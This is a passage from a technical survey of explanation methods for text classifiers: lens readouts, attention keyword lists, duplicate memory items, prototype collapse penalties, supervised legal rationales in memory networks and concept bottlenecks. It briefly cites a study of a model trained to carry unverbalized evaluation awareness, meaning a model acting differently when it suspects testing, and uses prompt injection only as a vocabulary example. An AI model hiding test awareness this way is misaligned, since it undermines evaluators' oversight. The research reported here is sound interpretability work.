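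The opposite mismatch also occurs, when a vector affects what the model does but its readable words don't show that effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its internal state, even though the logit lens doesn't reveal the task's answers in them. In Gurnee and colleagues' measurements, readable words accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal vectors. Much of the rest may be bookkeeping, but an empty or irrelevant list of words is still weak evidence that the model is ignoring something.

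These findings come mostly from Anthropic's models, which outsiders can't inspect. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic released its code, and other researchers have since used the J-lens on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

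### Single tokens and their neighbours

A vocabulary has far more words than an internal vector has numbers, so the words' vectors must overlap. After a model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens returned "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 words are typically active at once, but Dehaene and colleagues point out that several of these may describe aspects of the same thing. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the readout at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

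Spelling variants and translations make the lists even longer. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) deals with them by adding up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages, which requires having a dictionary and deciding which concept to look for.

Ideas without a single-token name cause the reverse problem. "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions for a model in text it will read, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looks for names by the first token of each main word, so two names that begin alike can be confused.

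Testing for a particular idea with a lens requires choosing the words that stand for it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the J-lens to predict whether a specially trained model would produce a certain marker. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median score over four benchmarks was 0.53 with Anthropic's readout and 0.72 with an extended word list. Searching the vocabulary requires no labels, but checking whether a chosen word list works still requires labelled examples like these.

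### Keyword lists for a whole class

A classifier can share a vocabulary with its explanations in a simpler way, if a developer collects the words that received high relevance scores across a whole corpus and lists them by class. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, do this with attention weights. A word w gets the following score for class l:

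score(w, l) = A(w, l) / (F(w) + γ).

A(w, l) is the total attention w receives across all training texts that the model assigns to l, F(w) is the number of times w occurs in the whole training set, and γ is a constant.

Suppose γ is 1,000. If "boston" occurs 4,000 times and has a total attention of 600 in business articles, its score is 600 / (4,000 + 1,000), or 0.12. If "the" occurs 500,000 times and has a total attention of 1,000, it scores about 0.002, because dividing by frequency removes most of the advantage of common words. A typing error that occurs once, with an attention weight of 0.9, scores about 0.0009, because adding γ to the count lowers the scores of rare words.

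"Boston" was among the top keywords for the business category in a classifier trained on 40,000 news articles. Shi and colleagues checked the data and found that many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. For positive film reviews, the top two keywords were "8" and "7", because many reviewers include a rating out of ten. A developer could easily miss such patterns when reading one highlighted text at a time.

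Shi and colleagues also built a classifier that sorts its keywords into groups, the Abstraction-Aggregation Network. Its first attention layer has ten units in the reported explanations. Each unit has a learned vector and gives most weight to the words whose vectors match it, so it acts much like the centre of a cluster. A second layer weights the ten units. A word's total attention is

αₜ = Σₖ βₖ · αₖₜ,

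where αₖₜ is unit k's weight on the word and βₖ is the weight of the unit. For sports articles, one unit collected "quarterback", "player" and "striker", and another collected "coach", "manager" and "commissioner". Accuracy on the news articles stayed about the same as with ordinary attention, at roughly 92% with BERT. Three of the ten units collected mainly punctuation and fragments. Shi and colleagues say that these had the least influence, but in business articles one of them had a slightly higher score (0.056) than the unit for occupations (0.054).

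To check that the keywords mattered, they built a second, very simple classifier that multiplied the keyword scores of the five most-attended words in each text. It agreed with the original model on 84% to 86% of texts. The original model was wrong 16% to 22% of the time where the two disagreed, compared with 5% to 6% where they agreed, so disagreement is a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong. The agreement is weaker evidence that the original model relies on the keywords, because "Boston" would help the simple classifier even if the original model did not use it and identified business articles by other words. Editing the texts, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did with film ratings, would test reliance more directly.

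Aggregation averages out attention weights that are high by chance, but it preserves systematic errors, such as those from a head that always attends to the same irrelevant word. A class's keyword list is also a global explanation, so every positive review gets the same one, whereas a vocabulary projection starts from the vector of a particular text. Keyword lists are also as repetitive as a lens's readouts. The top 20 keywords for negative film reviews include "disappointed", "disappointing" and "disappointment", and "awful", "terrible", "horrible" and "dreadful".

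## Why do memories return near-duplicates, and what helps?

A search for phrases that match the soup review might return "great food", "Great food!" and "the food was great", which all give the reader the same reason. If the developer collected phrases from thousands of reviews, the memory probably contains many such near-duplicates. A prototype model learns its items instead, and several prototypes can converge during training until they stand for the same phrase. Others may end up so far from all real text that no input ever matches them, and a common remedy for converging prototypes may cause this.

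### What copies do to the weights

Near-duplicates arrive together because the search scores each item separately. For a query u and two items m₁ and m₂,

|u · m₁ − u · m₂| ≤ ‖u‖ · ‖m₁ − m₂‖,

so two items with nearly the same vector must have nearly the same score. If one is at the top of the list, the other will be close behind.

Suppose three phrases score 2, 1 and 0, and the store then gains three more copies of the best one.

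| | Score | Softmax, no copies | Softmax, four copies of the first | Sigmoid, with or without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phrase | 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 each, 0.89 together | 0.88 each |
| Second phrase | 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Third phrase | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The top three results are now the same phrase. Each copy looks less important than the single phrase did, although the phrase as a whole has gained weight. In general, n copies with score s add

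n · eˢ = e^(s + ln n)

to the sum in the softmax, as much as one item with a score of s + ln n. Four copies are worth an extra 1.39 points, which can be enough to overtake a better match. If the second phrase had the four copies instead, they would have a combined weight of 0.56, against 0.38 for the first phrase. The list would still show the first phrase at the top, because each copy of the second would have a weight of only 0.14.

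Copies also mislead anyone who tests an item's importance by deleting it. With four copies of the first phrase, deleting one lowers the phrase's combined weight only from 0.89 to 0.86, so the phrase seems to matter little. Deleting all four would shift all the weight to the other two phrases.

Sigmoid weights are computed independently, so each copy still gets 0.88 and the other phrases' weights don't change. But the first phrase's combined weight rises from 0.88 to 3.52 and would rise further with each added copy, whereas under a softmax it could never exceed 1. With either sigmoid or softmax, the top three results are all the same phrase.

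### Cleaning the store or the list

A developer can remove copies before anyone searches the store. Exact copies are easy to find once a program has ignored capitals and punctuation. For near-duplicates, the program goes through the items one by one and keeps item i only if

cos(mᵢ, mⱼ) < τ for every item j already kept.

The threshold τ is hard to set. "The food was good" and "the food was not good" share most of their words, and an encoder may place them close together, so a low threshold could merge opposite opinions. Checking every pair in a store of 100,000 phrases would also take about five billion comparisons, though approximate search methods need far fewer.

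If the classifier uses the memory to make its prediction, removing copies can change the label. That isn't always an improvement, since fifty positive reviews that all praise the soup may be better evidence than one. A developer can keep this evidence by storing an exact copy once, with its count n, and adding ln n to its score. The softmax then gives the same prediction as before, and the list shows the phrase once with its full weight of 0.89. (Copies with different labels have to stay separate.)

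Re-ranking leaves the store alone and changes only which results the reader sees. A standard method from search engines, maximal marginal relevance, fills the list one place at a time with the item that has the highest

λ · sim(i, query) − (1 − λ) · maxⱼ sim(i, j),

where j runs over the items already on the list. Suppose "great food" is in first place. The candidates for second place are "the food was great", "excellent taste" and "long wait", whose similarities to the query are 0.89, 0.8 and 0.5, and whose similarities to "great food" are 0.98, 0.6 and 0.1. With λ = 0.7 their values are 0.33, 0.38 and 0.32, so "excellent taste" comes second. With λ = 0.5, "long wait" does.

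Re-ranking suits a reader who wants a varied set of examples similar to the input. It is a poor choice when the model uses the memory to make its prediction, because the list may include an item that barely affected the label and leave out one that affected it strongly. In that case, grouping the near-duplicates and showing their combined weight is safer.

### Why learned prototypes converge

Removing duplicates from the training text doesn't prevent prototypes from converging. A classifier's main loss depends only on whether its labels are right, so the loss doesn't penalize two prototypes for both detecting praise for food. If two prototypes are identical and the later layers treat them alike, they receive identical gradients, and training on that loss will never separate them.

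Most recent research on the problem concerns images. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) traces it to training the encoder and the prototypes together under one loss, which lets the model take a shortcut by making the prototypes alike. How far they converge depends on the task. In the image encoder DINOv2, the paper measured 98% collapse among prototypes trained on whole images, but only 15.9% among those trained on parts of images. To fix this, it updates the prototypes with a separate objective.

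### Keeping prototypes apart, and close to real sentences

ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence of a review to one prototype, has a penalty for prototypes that are too close together. Hong and colleagues find the smallest distance d_min between any two prototypes and add

L_div = σ(η(δ − d_min))

to the loss, where σ is the sigmoid, δ is the desired minimum distance and η sets how sharply the penalty falls. They set both constants to 1. Two identical prototypes then give a penalty of 0.73, a distance of exactly 1 still gives 0.50, and a distance of 5 gives 0.02. The term therefore keeps pushing well after the prototypes have reached the minimum distance. It also acts only on the closest pair at any moment, out of 19,900 pairs among 200 prototypes.

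With only this term and the one for accuracy, Hong and colleagues saw prototypes drift away from the sentences during training. The prototypes had started out as real sentences, chosen from the centres of clusters in the training data. A prototype far from every sentence satisfies the distance penalty perfectly, but the real sentence nearest to it, which is what the reader sees, may have little to do with it. To correct this, they added a prototypicality term,

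L_proto = (1/M) · Σₜ minₖ d(eₜ, pₖ),

where the sum runs over all M training sentences, eₜ is a sentence's vector and pₖ is a prototype. The term is the average distance from a sentence to its nearest prototype, so minimising it keeps every sentence close to at least one of them.

On hotel reviews, accuracy stayed high over a wide range of weights for the two terms, including zero, and was best with small positive weights. The drift therefore reduced accuracy very little, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could have missed it.

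Hong and colleagues also asked 111 people to match sentences to prototypes. For each sentence, people chose from the model's pick, two random other prototypes, and "none of the above". They agreed with ProtoryNet's choices more often than with those of ProSeNet, an older model that matches whole texts. Redundant prototypes would lower agreement, because people can't reliably choose the right one from two that mean the same thing. However, the study compared two different models, not ProtoryNet with and without its diversity term.

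### Prototypes that no sentence matches

Hong and colleagues suspect that the diversity term caused almost half of the prototypes in their Amazon model to go unused. If a few prototypes are enough to cover the data, the term pushes the spare ones away from those few, and so away from the sentences.

The formulas make this plausible. The prototypicality term pulls only the nearest prototype toward each sentence, and the later layers receive only that prototype's similarity. A prototype that is never nearest therefore gets almost no gradient from either source. The diversity term can still move it, but only away from another prototype.

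Pruning prototypes that are rarely the closest match removes these spares. In the Amazon model, a threshold of 0.5% removed 186 of the 200 prototypes and left accuracy at 0.918. Starting with 100 or 400 prototypes gave a similar pattern, so a developer can start with too many and prune.

Pruning by frequency doesn't detect duplicates, though. The 15 prototypes left in the Yelp review model include one about an order that "took forever" and another about a kitchen that hadn't started on an order. Duplicates can even make pruning remove a useful pattern. If 0.8% of sentences mention food poisoning and they are split equally between two identical prototypes, each has a frequency of 0.4% and both fall below the threshold and are removed.

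### ProtoLens

A whole sentence can contain both praise and criticism, so Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification Through Prototype Learning*, match prototypes to shorter passages. Their model, ProtoLens, cuts a review into short runs of words (runs of five worked best). It computes the cosine similarity between each run and each prototype, then fits a mixture of bell curves to find where in the review the similarity is high. The curve with the largest weight sets the centre and length of the passage for that prototype. The encoder turns each passage into a vector, and a logistic regression predicts the label from the passages' similarities to their prototypes.

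To keep prototypes close to real text, ProtoLens clusters the training sentences and takes the 50 sentences nearest to each cluster's centre as candidates. During training, it repeatedly moves each prototype towards the average of its three nearest candidates. This serves the same purpose as ProtoryNet's prototypicality term without adding a term to the loss.

The diversity term is

L_div = Σᵢ≠ⱼ (1 − cos(pᵢ, pⱼ)),

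which grows as the prototypes point in more different directions. The 2024 preprint adds it to the loss and describes minimising it, which would pull the prototypes together. In the conference version, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *ProtoLens*, subtract it and describe maximising it. The accuracies are the same in both versions, so the plus sign was probably a misprint.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the full model | Loss without the diversity term | Loss without alignment to real sentences |
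|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.903 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Amazon | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Yelp | 0.962 | 0.031 | 0.019 |
| Hotel | 0.963 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Steam | 0.931 | 0.014 | 0.008 |

Removing the diversity term lowered accuracy on every dataset, and by more than removing the alignment did. Accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.882 on IMDB and from 0.962 to 0.931 on Yelp. The Yelp test set has 30,000 reviews, so that drop means about 930 more misclassified reviews. The hotel dataset has only 4,508 reviews. If a fifth of them were used for testing, the drop would be about 14 reviews, which could easily be chance.

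### Better explanations or better classification?

Wei and Zhu infer from the lower accuracy that redundant prototypes also make the model less interpretable. The ablation doesn't support that inference, because it measures only accuracy, not how similar the prototypes became or whether readers found them harder to tell apart. Accuracy may have fallen simply because redundant prototypes give the logistic regression less useful information.

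The prototypes of the full model suggest that the term has a limited effect on redundancy. In a film-review model with only ten prototypes, one stands for sentences such as "It's talky, illogical, slow, and ultimately very boring" and another for "It is slow, boring and bordering on pointless." Their sentiment scores are −0.956 and −0.421. If two prototypes had the same similarity s to every review, they would contribute

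w₁s + w₂s = (w₁ + w₂)s,

and any two weights with the same sum would give the same prediction. The closer two prototypes are, the less their separate weights mean.

One likely reason for near-duplicates is that the diversity term adds up the distances between all pairs of prototypes, so many well-separated pairs can make up for one nearly identical pair. The term's weight in the loss is also only 0.001. Making two perpendicular prototypes identical raises the loss by 0.002, while raising the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers it by 0.011. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) likewise argues that, in image models, the classification loss overpowers such soft penalties and only hard geometric limits on the prototypes will keep them apart.

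An experiment with images shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring the explanations themselves. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, trained a model that retrieves three images for each prediction. One of its penalties is

L_div = Σᵢ c̄ᵢ log c̄ᵢ,

where c̄ᵢ is item i's average weight over a batch of inputs. It is lowest when the model uses all items equally, so it discourages unused items. A second penalty encourages each prediction to rely on about three items. Removing both left accuracy almost unchanged on a set of small photographs (96.69% against 96.74%), but the retrieved images looked less like the input. A measure of visual difference rose from 0.540 to 0.582. Another measure, of how much information the retrieved images share with the input, improved from 0.121 to 0.149, so even direct measures can disagree.

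Penalties based on how evenly a model spreads its weights also fail to detect copies. Raising e to the entropy of the weights, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, gives an effective number of items. This number is 2.3 for the three phrases above. It rises to 5.2 after the first phrase gains its copies, as if the explanation had become more varied, but falls to 1.5 if we count the copies as one phrase.

Image researchers have begun to measure redundancy directly. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) introduced a Distinctiveness Score. It also forms prototypes from clusters of image features rather than learning them by gradient. *Diverse by Design* (2026) still claims that earlier prototype networks lacked quantitative measures of diversity, and proposes its own.

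For text, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much thinner. *ProtoSiTex* (Nareti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) alternates between finding prototypes without labels and training the classifier with labels, which resembles the separate objective proposed for image models. Having varied prototypes also doesn't guarantee that explanations are faithful. Koulogeorge et al. (2025) identify two points in the design of prototype-based language models where an explanation can depart from the model's actual reasoning, and propose a way to realign the two.

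### Competition between slots

Penalties aren't the only way to separate prototypes, because the model can also make them compete for parts of the input. Suppose slot A scores "great" at 3 and "soup" at 1, while slot B scores them at 2 and 1. Ordinary attention applies a softmax over the words, so A puts 0.88 of its weight on "great" and B puts 0.73 there. Both highlight the same word. With competition, the softmax runs over the slots:

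aₖₜ = e^(sₖₜ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼₜ),

where sₖₜ is slot k's score for word t. A now gets 0.73 of "great" and B gets 0.27, while each gets 0.5 of "soup". B's strongest word is therefore "soup". Two slots with identical scores would still share everything equally, so competition only helps slots that already differ a little.

*OPAL* (2026) uses competition of this kind in image classifiers. Its collapse score is 0 when all the prototypes for a class peak at different places in the image and 1 when they all peak at the same place. With competition, the prototypes usually covered distinct regions, whereas many had settled on one or two dominant regions without it. In a text, however, two slots could peak at different places but on words with the same meaning, such as "great" and "wonderful".

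### When the input repeats itself

Redundant words in an input cause some of the same trouble as copies in a memory. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive label, deleting one doesn't change the label. Similarly, deleting one of four stored copies of a phrase barely changes the phrase's combined weight. Shapley values split the credit between the two words, much as a softmax splits it among the copies.

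Redundant words in an input need a different remedy, though. Merging copies in a list of retrieved phrases loses little information if the list gives their number. But hiding "wonderful" would falsely suggest to the reader that the label depends on "great". An input explanation should therefore keep both words and mark them as alternatives.

Interchangeable words are harder to find than near-duplicate items in a memory. A program can detect similar items by comparing their vectors, without running the classifier. But words can be interchangeable for a classifier without being similar in meaning, as "delicious" and "cheap" might be in a restaurant review. To find these pairs by removal, a program has to delete words two at a time and rerun the classifier, and a 100-word review has 4,950 pairs.

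## Does a memory need labels for the right item?

A developer who stores 28 expert reasons why a contract clause may be unfair has to get the classifier to pick the reason that fits. Under weak supervision, the developer trains the classifier only on the labels "fair" and "unfair" and hopes that it learns to pick sensible reasons. Under strong supervision, experts also mark which stored reasons apply to each training clause, and training penalises the classifier for ranking other reasons above the marked ones. The marks might get the classifier to use its memory at all, and they might steer it to the right item, but they take a lot of expert time.

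### A penalty for ranking the wrong item first

Ruggeri and colleagues, whose detector of unfair clauses stores legal rationales, use a max-margin loss for strong supervision. For an unfair clause x, let m₊ be a rationale that the experts linked to it and m₋ one that they didn't. Each such pair adds

max(0, γ − σ(s(x, m₊)) + σ(s(x, m₋))),

where s is the similarity score from the memory lookup, σ(s) is the resulting sigmoid weight, and γ is the margin, which they set to 0.5. The penalty is the average over all pairs and all unfair clauses, and training adds it to the ordinary loss for wrong labels.

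Suppose the linked rationale has a weight of 0.8, two others have weights of 0.1 and 0.6, and the margin is 0.5. The pair with the 0.1 rationale adds nothing to the loss, because the gap of 0.7 exceeds the margin. The pair with the 0.6 rationale adds 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.6, or 0.3.

No weight can be negative, so the penalty can be zero only if the linked rationale's weight is at least 0.5. Fair clauses have no linked rationale, so the detector uses sigmoid weights, which can all be close to 0.

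### The contract studies

The corpus consists of the terms of service of 100 online companies, including Airbnb, Netflix and TikTok. Four legal experts collected and analysed the contracts over eighteen months, and marked 2,346 of the 21,063 sentences as potentially or clearly unfair. They wrote 79 rationales for five categories of unfair clause, and linked each clause to the rationales that applied. One sentence from the terms of Box, a file-storage company, received seven links because it excluded liability for lost data, lost profits, damage to reputation and more. The eighteen months include the search for unfair clauses, so the linking alone took less time, but it required legal training.

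Ruggeri and colleagues used a simple memory network that averages word vectors. *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations* replaces the network's encoder with BERT or the smaller DistilBERT to make MemBERT and MemDistilBERT. The researchers used only 30 of the contracts to test how the method performs with little data.

Both studies used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. For each part, they trained three copies of the model and kept the one that classified best on separate validation data. They measured classification with F1, which is high only if the model flags most unfair clauses and few fair ones.

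Usage is the share of unfair clauses for which the model gives at least one rationale in the memory a weight above a threshold (0.5 for MemBERT). Coverage is the share for which at least one of these rationales is a linked one. The last column below shows how often the rationale with the highest weight was a linked one, which is a stricter measure.

| Category (number of rationales) | F1, BERT without memory | F1, MemBERT, weak / strong | Coverage, weak / strong | Top rationale correct, strong |
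|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration (8) | 0.442 | 0.477 / 0.524 | 66.7% / 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Unilateral change (7) | 0.547 | 0.581 / 0.541 | 71.9% / 86.5% | 80.9% |
| Content removal (17) | 0.653 | 0.617 / 0.616 | 36.2% / 91.4% | 46.6% |
| Limitation of liability (18) | 0.653 | 0.650 / 0.630 | 36.6% / 91.9% | 30.4% |
| Unilateral termination (28) | 0.724 | 0.723 / 0.740 | 19.8% / 87.6% | 38.0% |

The contrast is sharpest for unilateral termination, where a company reserves the right to end the contract. With weak supervision, MemBERT used its memory on 26 of the 121 unfair clauses (21.5%) and selected a correct rationale on 24. With strong supervision, it used its memory on all 121 and selected a correct rationale on 106. The top rationale was correct on only 46 of these. The figure of 106 is higher because coverage gives credit if any of the selected rationales is correct.

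Strong supervision raised coverage in every category but had no consistent effect on classification. In tests that focused on MemDistilBERT and the older memory network, none of the differences in classification on the 30 contracts were statistically significant, but strong supervision significantly improved MemDistilBERT's coverage in all five categories.

### Why the classifier can ignore its memory

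MemBERT with weak supervision scored 0.723 on termination clauses, though it didn't use its memory on nearly four in five of them. Plain BERT scored 0.724, so a model can evidently do the task from the clause alone. As in other memory networks, MemBERT's final layer also receives the input's own vector. If that vector is enough to predict the label, choosing better rationales wouldn't reduce the error, so training on labels alone doesn't improve the lookup.

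Termination clauses in Ruggeri and colleagues' larger study are an even starker case. The weakly supervised network never used its memory and reached an F1 of 0.664, while the strongly supervised one used it on 99.8% of the clauses and reached 0.666. Both did better than a convolutional network without a memory, which reached 0.612. Judging by these scores alone, someone could easily credit the rationales with the improvement, though the weakly supervised network had selected none of them.

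Rationales can still have influence when usage is zero, because weights below the threshold count in the weighted sum even though the metric ignores them. If all 28 rationales had a weight of 0.4, usage at a threshold of 0.5 would be zero, but together they would add about as much to the sum as eleven rationales with a weight of 1.

The memory may have helped with arbitration, the rarest of the five categories. The 30 contracts contain only 45 unfair arbitration clauses, and F1 rose from 0.442 without a memory to 0.524 with a strongly supervised memory. A written rationale is in effect another description of the class, which could help when there are few examples to learn from. But with so few clauses, the difference could also be chance.

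### Faithfulness or agreement with lawyers?

One objection to strong supervision is that it teaches the model to agree with the annotators. A developer could train a separate classifier to predict the linked rationales and print its answers next to the model's predicted label. Those answers would look just as convincing but have no effect on the prediction.

Strong supervision goes further than that, because the penalty changes the weights with which the rationales enter the final layer's input. But that part of the input may still have little effect on the prediction. The termination results are consistent with this, since raising usage from 0 to 99.8% changed F1 by only 0.002. They don't prove it, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

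To find out whether a model's labels depend on its rationales, the researchers would have to delete or swap rationales in the trained model and see whether the labels change, as Nti did with a different kind of memory. Neither contract study reports such a test. The usage figure can't replace it, because the metric counts a rationale as used once its weight reaches 0.5, and the penalty's margin of 0.5 pushes each linked rationale's weight to at least that level. Usage of 100% therefore mainly shows that training satisfied the penalty.

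Agreement with the lawyers is also less impressive when compared with a baseline from Ruggeri and colleagues that always names the most frequent rationale in a category, whatever the clause contains. For termination, the baseline was right on 38.8% of unfair clauses and the strongly supervised network's top choice on 38.7%. For unilateral change, the figures were 83.7% and 85.0%. For limitation of liability, the baseline was right on 67.6% of all the clauses. The network used its memory on only 17% of them, and its top choice was right on 32.1% of those. The 30-contract study has no such baseline, but MemBERT's 38.0% for termination is no better than the baseline's result on the larger corpus.

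The network learns something about individual clauses. For termination clauses, it selected about four of the 28 rationales on average, and its selection included one linked to the clause 63% of the time. A random selection of that size would include a particular rationale only 14% of the time.

A consumer organisation might find a shortlist like this useful even if the classifier ignored it, since a lawyer could check the suggested reasons against the clause. But the tool's developers should then call them possible legal grounds, because they would need the missing deletion test to present them as the reason the program flagged the clause.

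### Rationales that differ by a few words

All seven rationales for unilateral change begin by stating that the provider may change the contract, services, goods or features unilaterally. They differ only in the ending: for any reason, without notice, by merely posting the new terms, and so on. *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations* suggests that this similarity may be why memories didn't improve classification in this category.

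These rationales are near-duplicates for the lookup. If two of them each have a weight of 0.7 but only one is linked, the pair adds the full margin of 0.5 to the penalty. Training can reduce this penalty only by making the encoder overemphasize the few words that differ. Merging the rationales would discard a distinction that may matter legally.

Links can also be incomplete. In one clause, Spotify reserves the right to modify or discontinue functions at any time, with or without notice. The experts linked it to the rationale about changes for any reason. MemDistilBERT gave that rationale the most weight under both kinds of supervision, but also gave high weights to others, including one about keeping the flexibility to update services, "including discontinuation". A lawyer might well accept that reason too, but the penalty treats it as a mistake. Incomplete links can therefore train a model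 to give good explanations low weights.

### Searching a sample of the memory

The encoder has to process every memory item again as its parameters change, and this becomes too expensive when the memory holds hundreds of sentences. MemBERT can therefore draw a small sample for each batch of inputs, consisting of five rationales in the contract study. The chance of drawing item i is proportional to its priority,

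pᵢ = (wᵢ + ε)^α,

where wᵢ is the item's importance, ε is a tiny constant that keeps every item in play, and α controls how strongly importance counts. With α = 0, all items are equally likely.

The researchers compared this uniform sampling with two ways of measuring importance. One takes the item's average weight over the positive examples in the batch. The other, called loss gain, first multiplies each weight by

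e^(loss without memory − loss with memory),

so that items gain priority when the memory improves the prediction. If an item has a weight of 0.6 and the memory lowers the loss from 0.9 to 0.5, the item's contribution is 0.6 × e^0.4, or about 0.9. This calculation compares the same model with and without its memory, which is close to the test of faithfulness that the study lacks, but the researchers used it only to choose samples.

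Sampling barely harmed classification overall. On termination clauses, weakly supervised MemBERT reached 0.753 with loss gain, its best score in the category. But sampling weakened the benefit of strong supervision. On arbitration clauses, the strongly supervised model fell from 0.524 with the full memory to between 0.459 and 0.480 with sampling.

One reason may be that the penalty can't raise the weight of a rationale that isn't in the sample. A uniform sample of five from 28 contains any particular rationale 18% of the time. The model also samples when it classifies new clauses, so the right rationale is often unavailable, and the same clause can get a different explanation on another run. Learned priorities don't solve this, because they reflect how useful an item is across the dataset, not for the clause being classified.

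### A larger memory and fewer links

The same researchers also tested a much larger memory on claim detection, which means deciding whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains a claim about a controversial topic. The memory held evidence, such as study results and expert statements, that annotators had linked to the claims it supports. It had 130 items for one topic and 642 for four. Each piece of evidence supported at most five claims, whereas many clauses shared the same legal rationale.

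With BERT, the full memory was too large for the hardware, so MemBERT sampled ten items at a time. With four topics, it reached an F1 of 0.428 under weak supervision and 0.432 under strong supervision with uniform sampling, compared with 0.450 for BERT alone. The older memory network could search all 642 items but did worse that way. Under strong supervision, its F1 was 0.281 with the full memory and between 0.348 and 0.354 with samples of ten. The researchers attribute such gains from sampling to the removal of irrelevant items.

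Strong supervision did little to help the models find the right evidence here. In one example, the input sentence was a claim that natural theories explain religious belief well enough to make gods unnecessary. Annotators had linked it to evidence about Freud's psychology of religion. MemBERT correctly classified the sentence as a claim, but the top item it retrieved was about the Catholic Church's teaching that reason can establish God's existence. That item is on the same topic but supports the opposing side.

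The results suggest that links are useful when many inputs share each item, as with legal rationales, because the model then has several examples of when an item applies. With one to five examples per item, it has little to learn from. A developer with hundreds of rarely used items would therefore gain little from the work of linking them.

### Removing the way around the memory

A developer can also make a classifier use its memory without links, by removing the direct connection between the input's vector and the final layer. *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) did this with concepts that the model learns from class labels alone.

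EDUCE has a fixed number of concepts, ten in the main experiments. For each concept, it picks an excerpt of three to ten words from the text and decides whether the excerpt shows that the concept is present. A linear classifier then predicts the class using only the ten yes-or-no answers. In a news story, for example, "retail sales bounced back" might activate a concept about the economy and "the government said" one about politics, and the classifier might then predict the business category.

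Without further guidance, such a model can use its concepts as an arbitrary code. Bouchacourt and Denoyer therefore train a second classifier to tell from an excerpt alone which concept picked it. The total loss is

L = L_output + λ · L_concept,  with L_concept = −Σ_c z_c log p(c | s_c),

where z_c is 1 if concept c is present and 0 otherwise, and s_c is the average word vector of its excerpt. The "label" for each excerpt is just the number of the concept that picked it, so nobody has to annotate anything. The loss is low when each concept's excerpts resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts.

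| | Accuracy, network reading the full text | Accuracy, EDUCE | Accuracy, EDUCE without L_concept | Concept recognised from excerpt, with / without L_concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, 14 classes | 98.75% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 82.4% / 25.9% |
| AG News, 4 classes | 92.08% | 87.5% | 88.2% | 78% / 31.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from reducing a text to ten yes-or-no answers. The concept loss lowers accuracy by less than one further point and makes the concepts far easier to tell apart.

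A concept can be easy to tell apart from the others without being meaningful to people. Most of the AG News concepts had an obvious theme, such as sport or finance, but one collected phrases about a music video, swimming and illegal downloads. The concepts were more convincing on beer reviews. Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained EDUCE to predict ratings for look, smell, palate and taste plus an overall score, without marking which passages discussed which aspect. For one concept, 97% of the selected words came from passages that annotators had marked as about appearance, and for another, 92% came from passages about smell. The separate aspect ratings must have helped, because a single positive or negative label would have given the model much less information.

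*Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, Gui and He, 2022) also uses only class labels. Its model learns topics such as "Inconsistent plot" from film reviews and lets sentences on similar topics influence one another more. The topics affect the computation, but the classifier also receives information from the sentences' own vectors, so it isn't restricted to the topics as EDUCE is to its concepts.

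### Language models as judges

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, add a check on whether people could understand the concepts. Their model, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concept vectors, which compete for each word of the text as the slots in the previous section did. If Aₘₗ is concept m's share of word l, the concept's total and the class scores are

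tₘ = Σₗ Aₘₗ  and  ŷ = Wt.

As in EDUCE, the class depends on the concepts alone, though here the final layer receives amounts instead of yes-or-no answers.

The first stage of training uses three losses. One is for wrong labels. A consistency loss penalises a concept whose features vary between the texts that activate it most, and a distinctiveness loss is meant to keep the average features of different concepts apart. (The paper prints a minus sign in the distinctiveness loss and also gives it a negative weight, −0.01. Together these would draw the concepts closer, so one of them is probably a slip.)

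In the second stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the ten texts that activate a concept most and either summarises what the highlighted words have in common or reports that it finds no relation. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, receives only the summary and marks the matching words in 100 further texts. If the summary describes the concept well, these marks should agree with the concept's own attention. The comprehensibility loss measures the disagreement:

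L_com = (1/M) Σₘ βₘ · average ‖Aₘ − Sₘ‖²,

where M is the number of concepts and Sₘ contains the language model's marks. The factor βₘ is the concept's average total multiplied by the sum of its absolute weights in W, so important concepts count for more. Suppose a concept gives three words 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, and GPT-4o-mini marks only the first. The squared distance is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.36, or 0.38, and nearly all of it comes from the third word, so training lowers that word's share. If GPT-4o found no relation, all the marks are set to 0, and training suppresses the concept. The process repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

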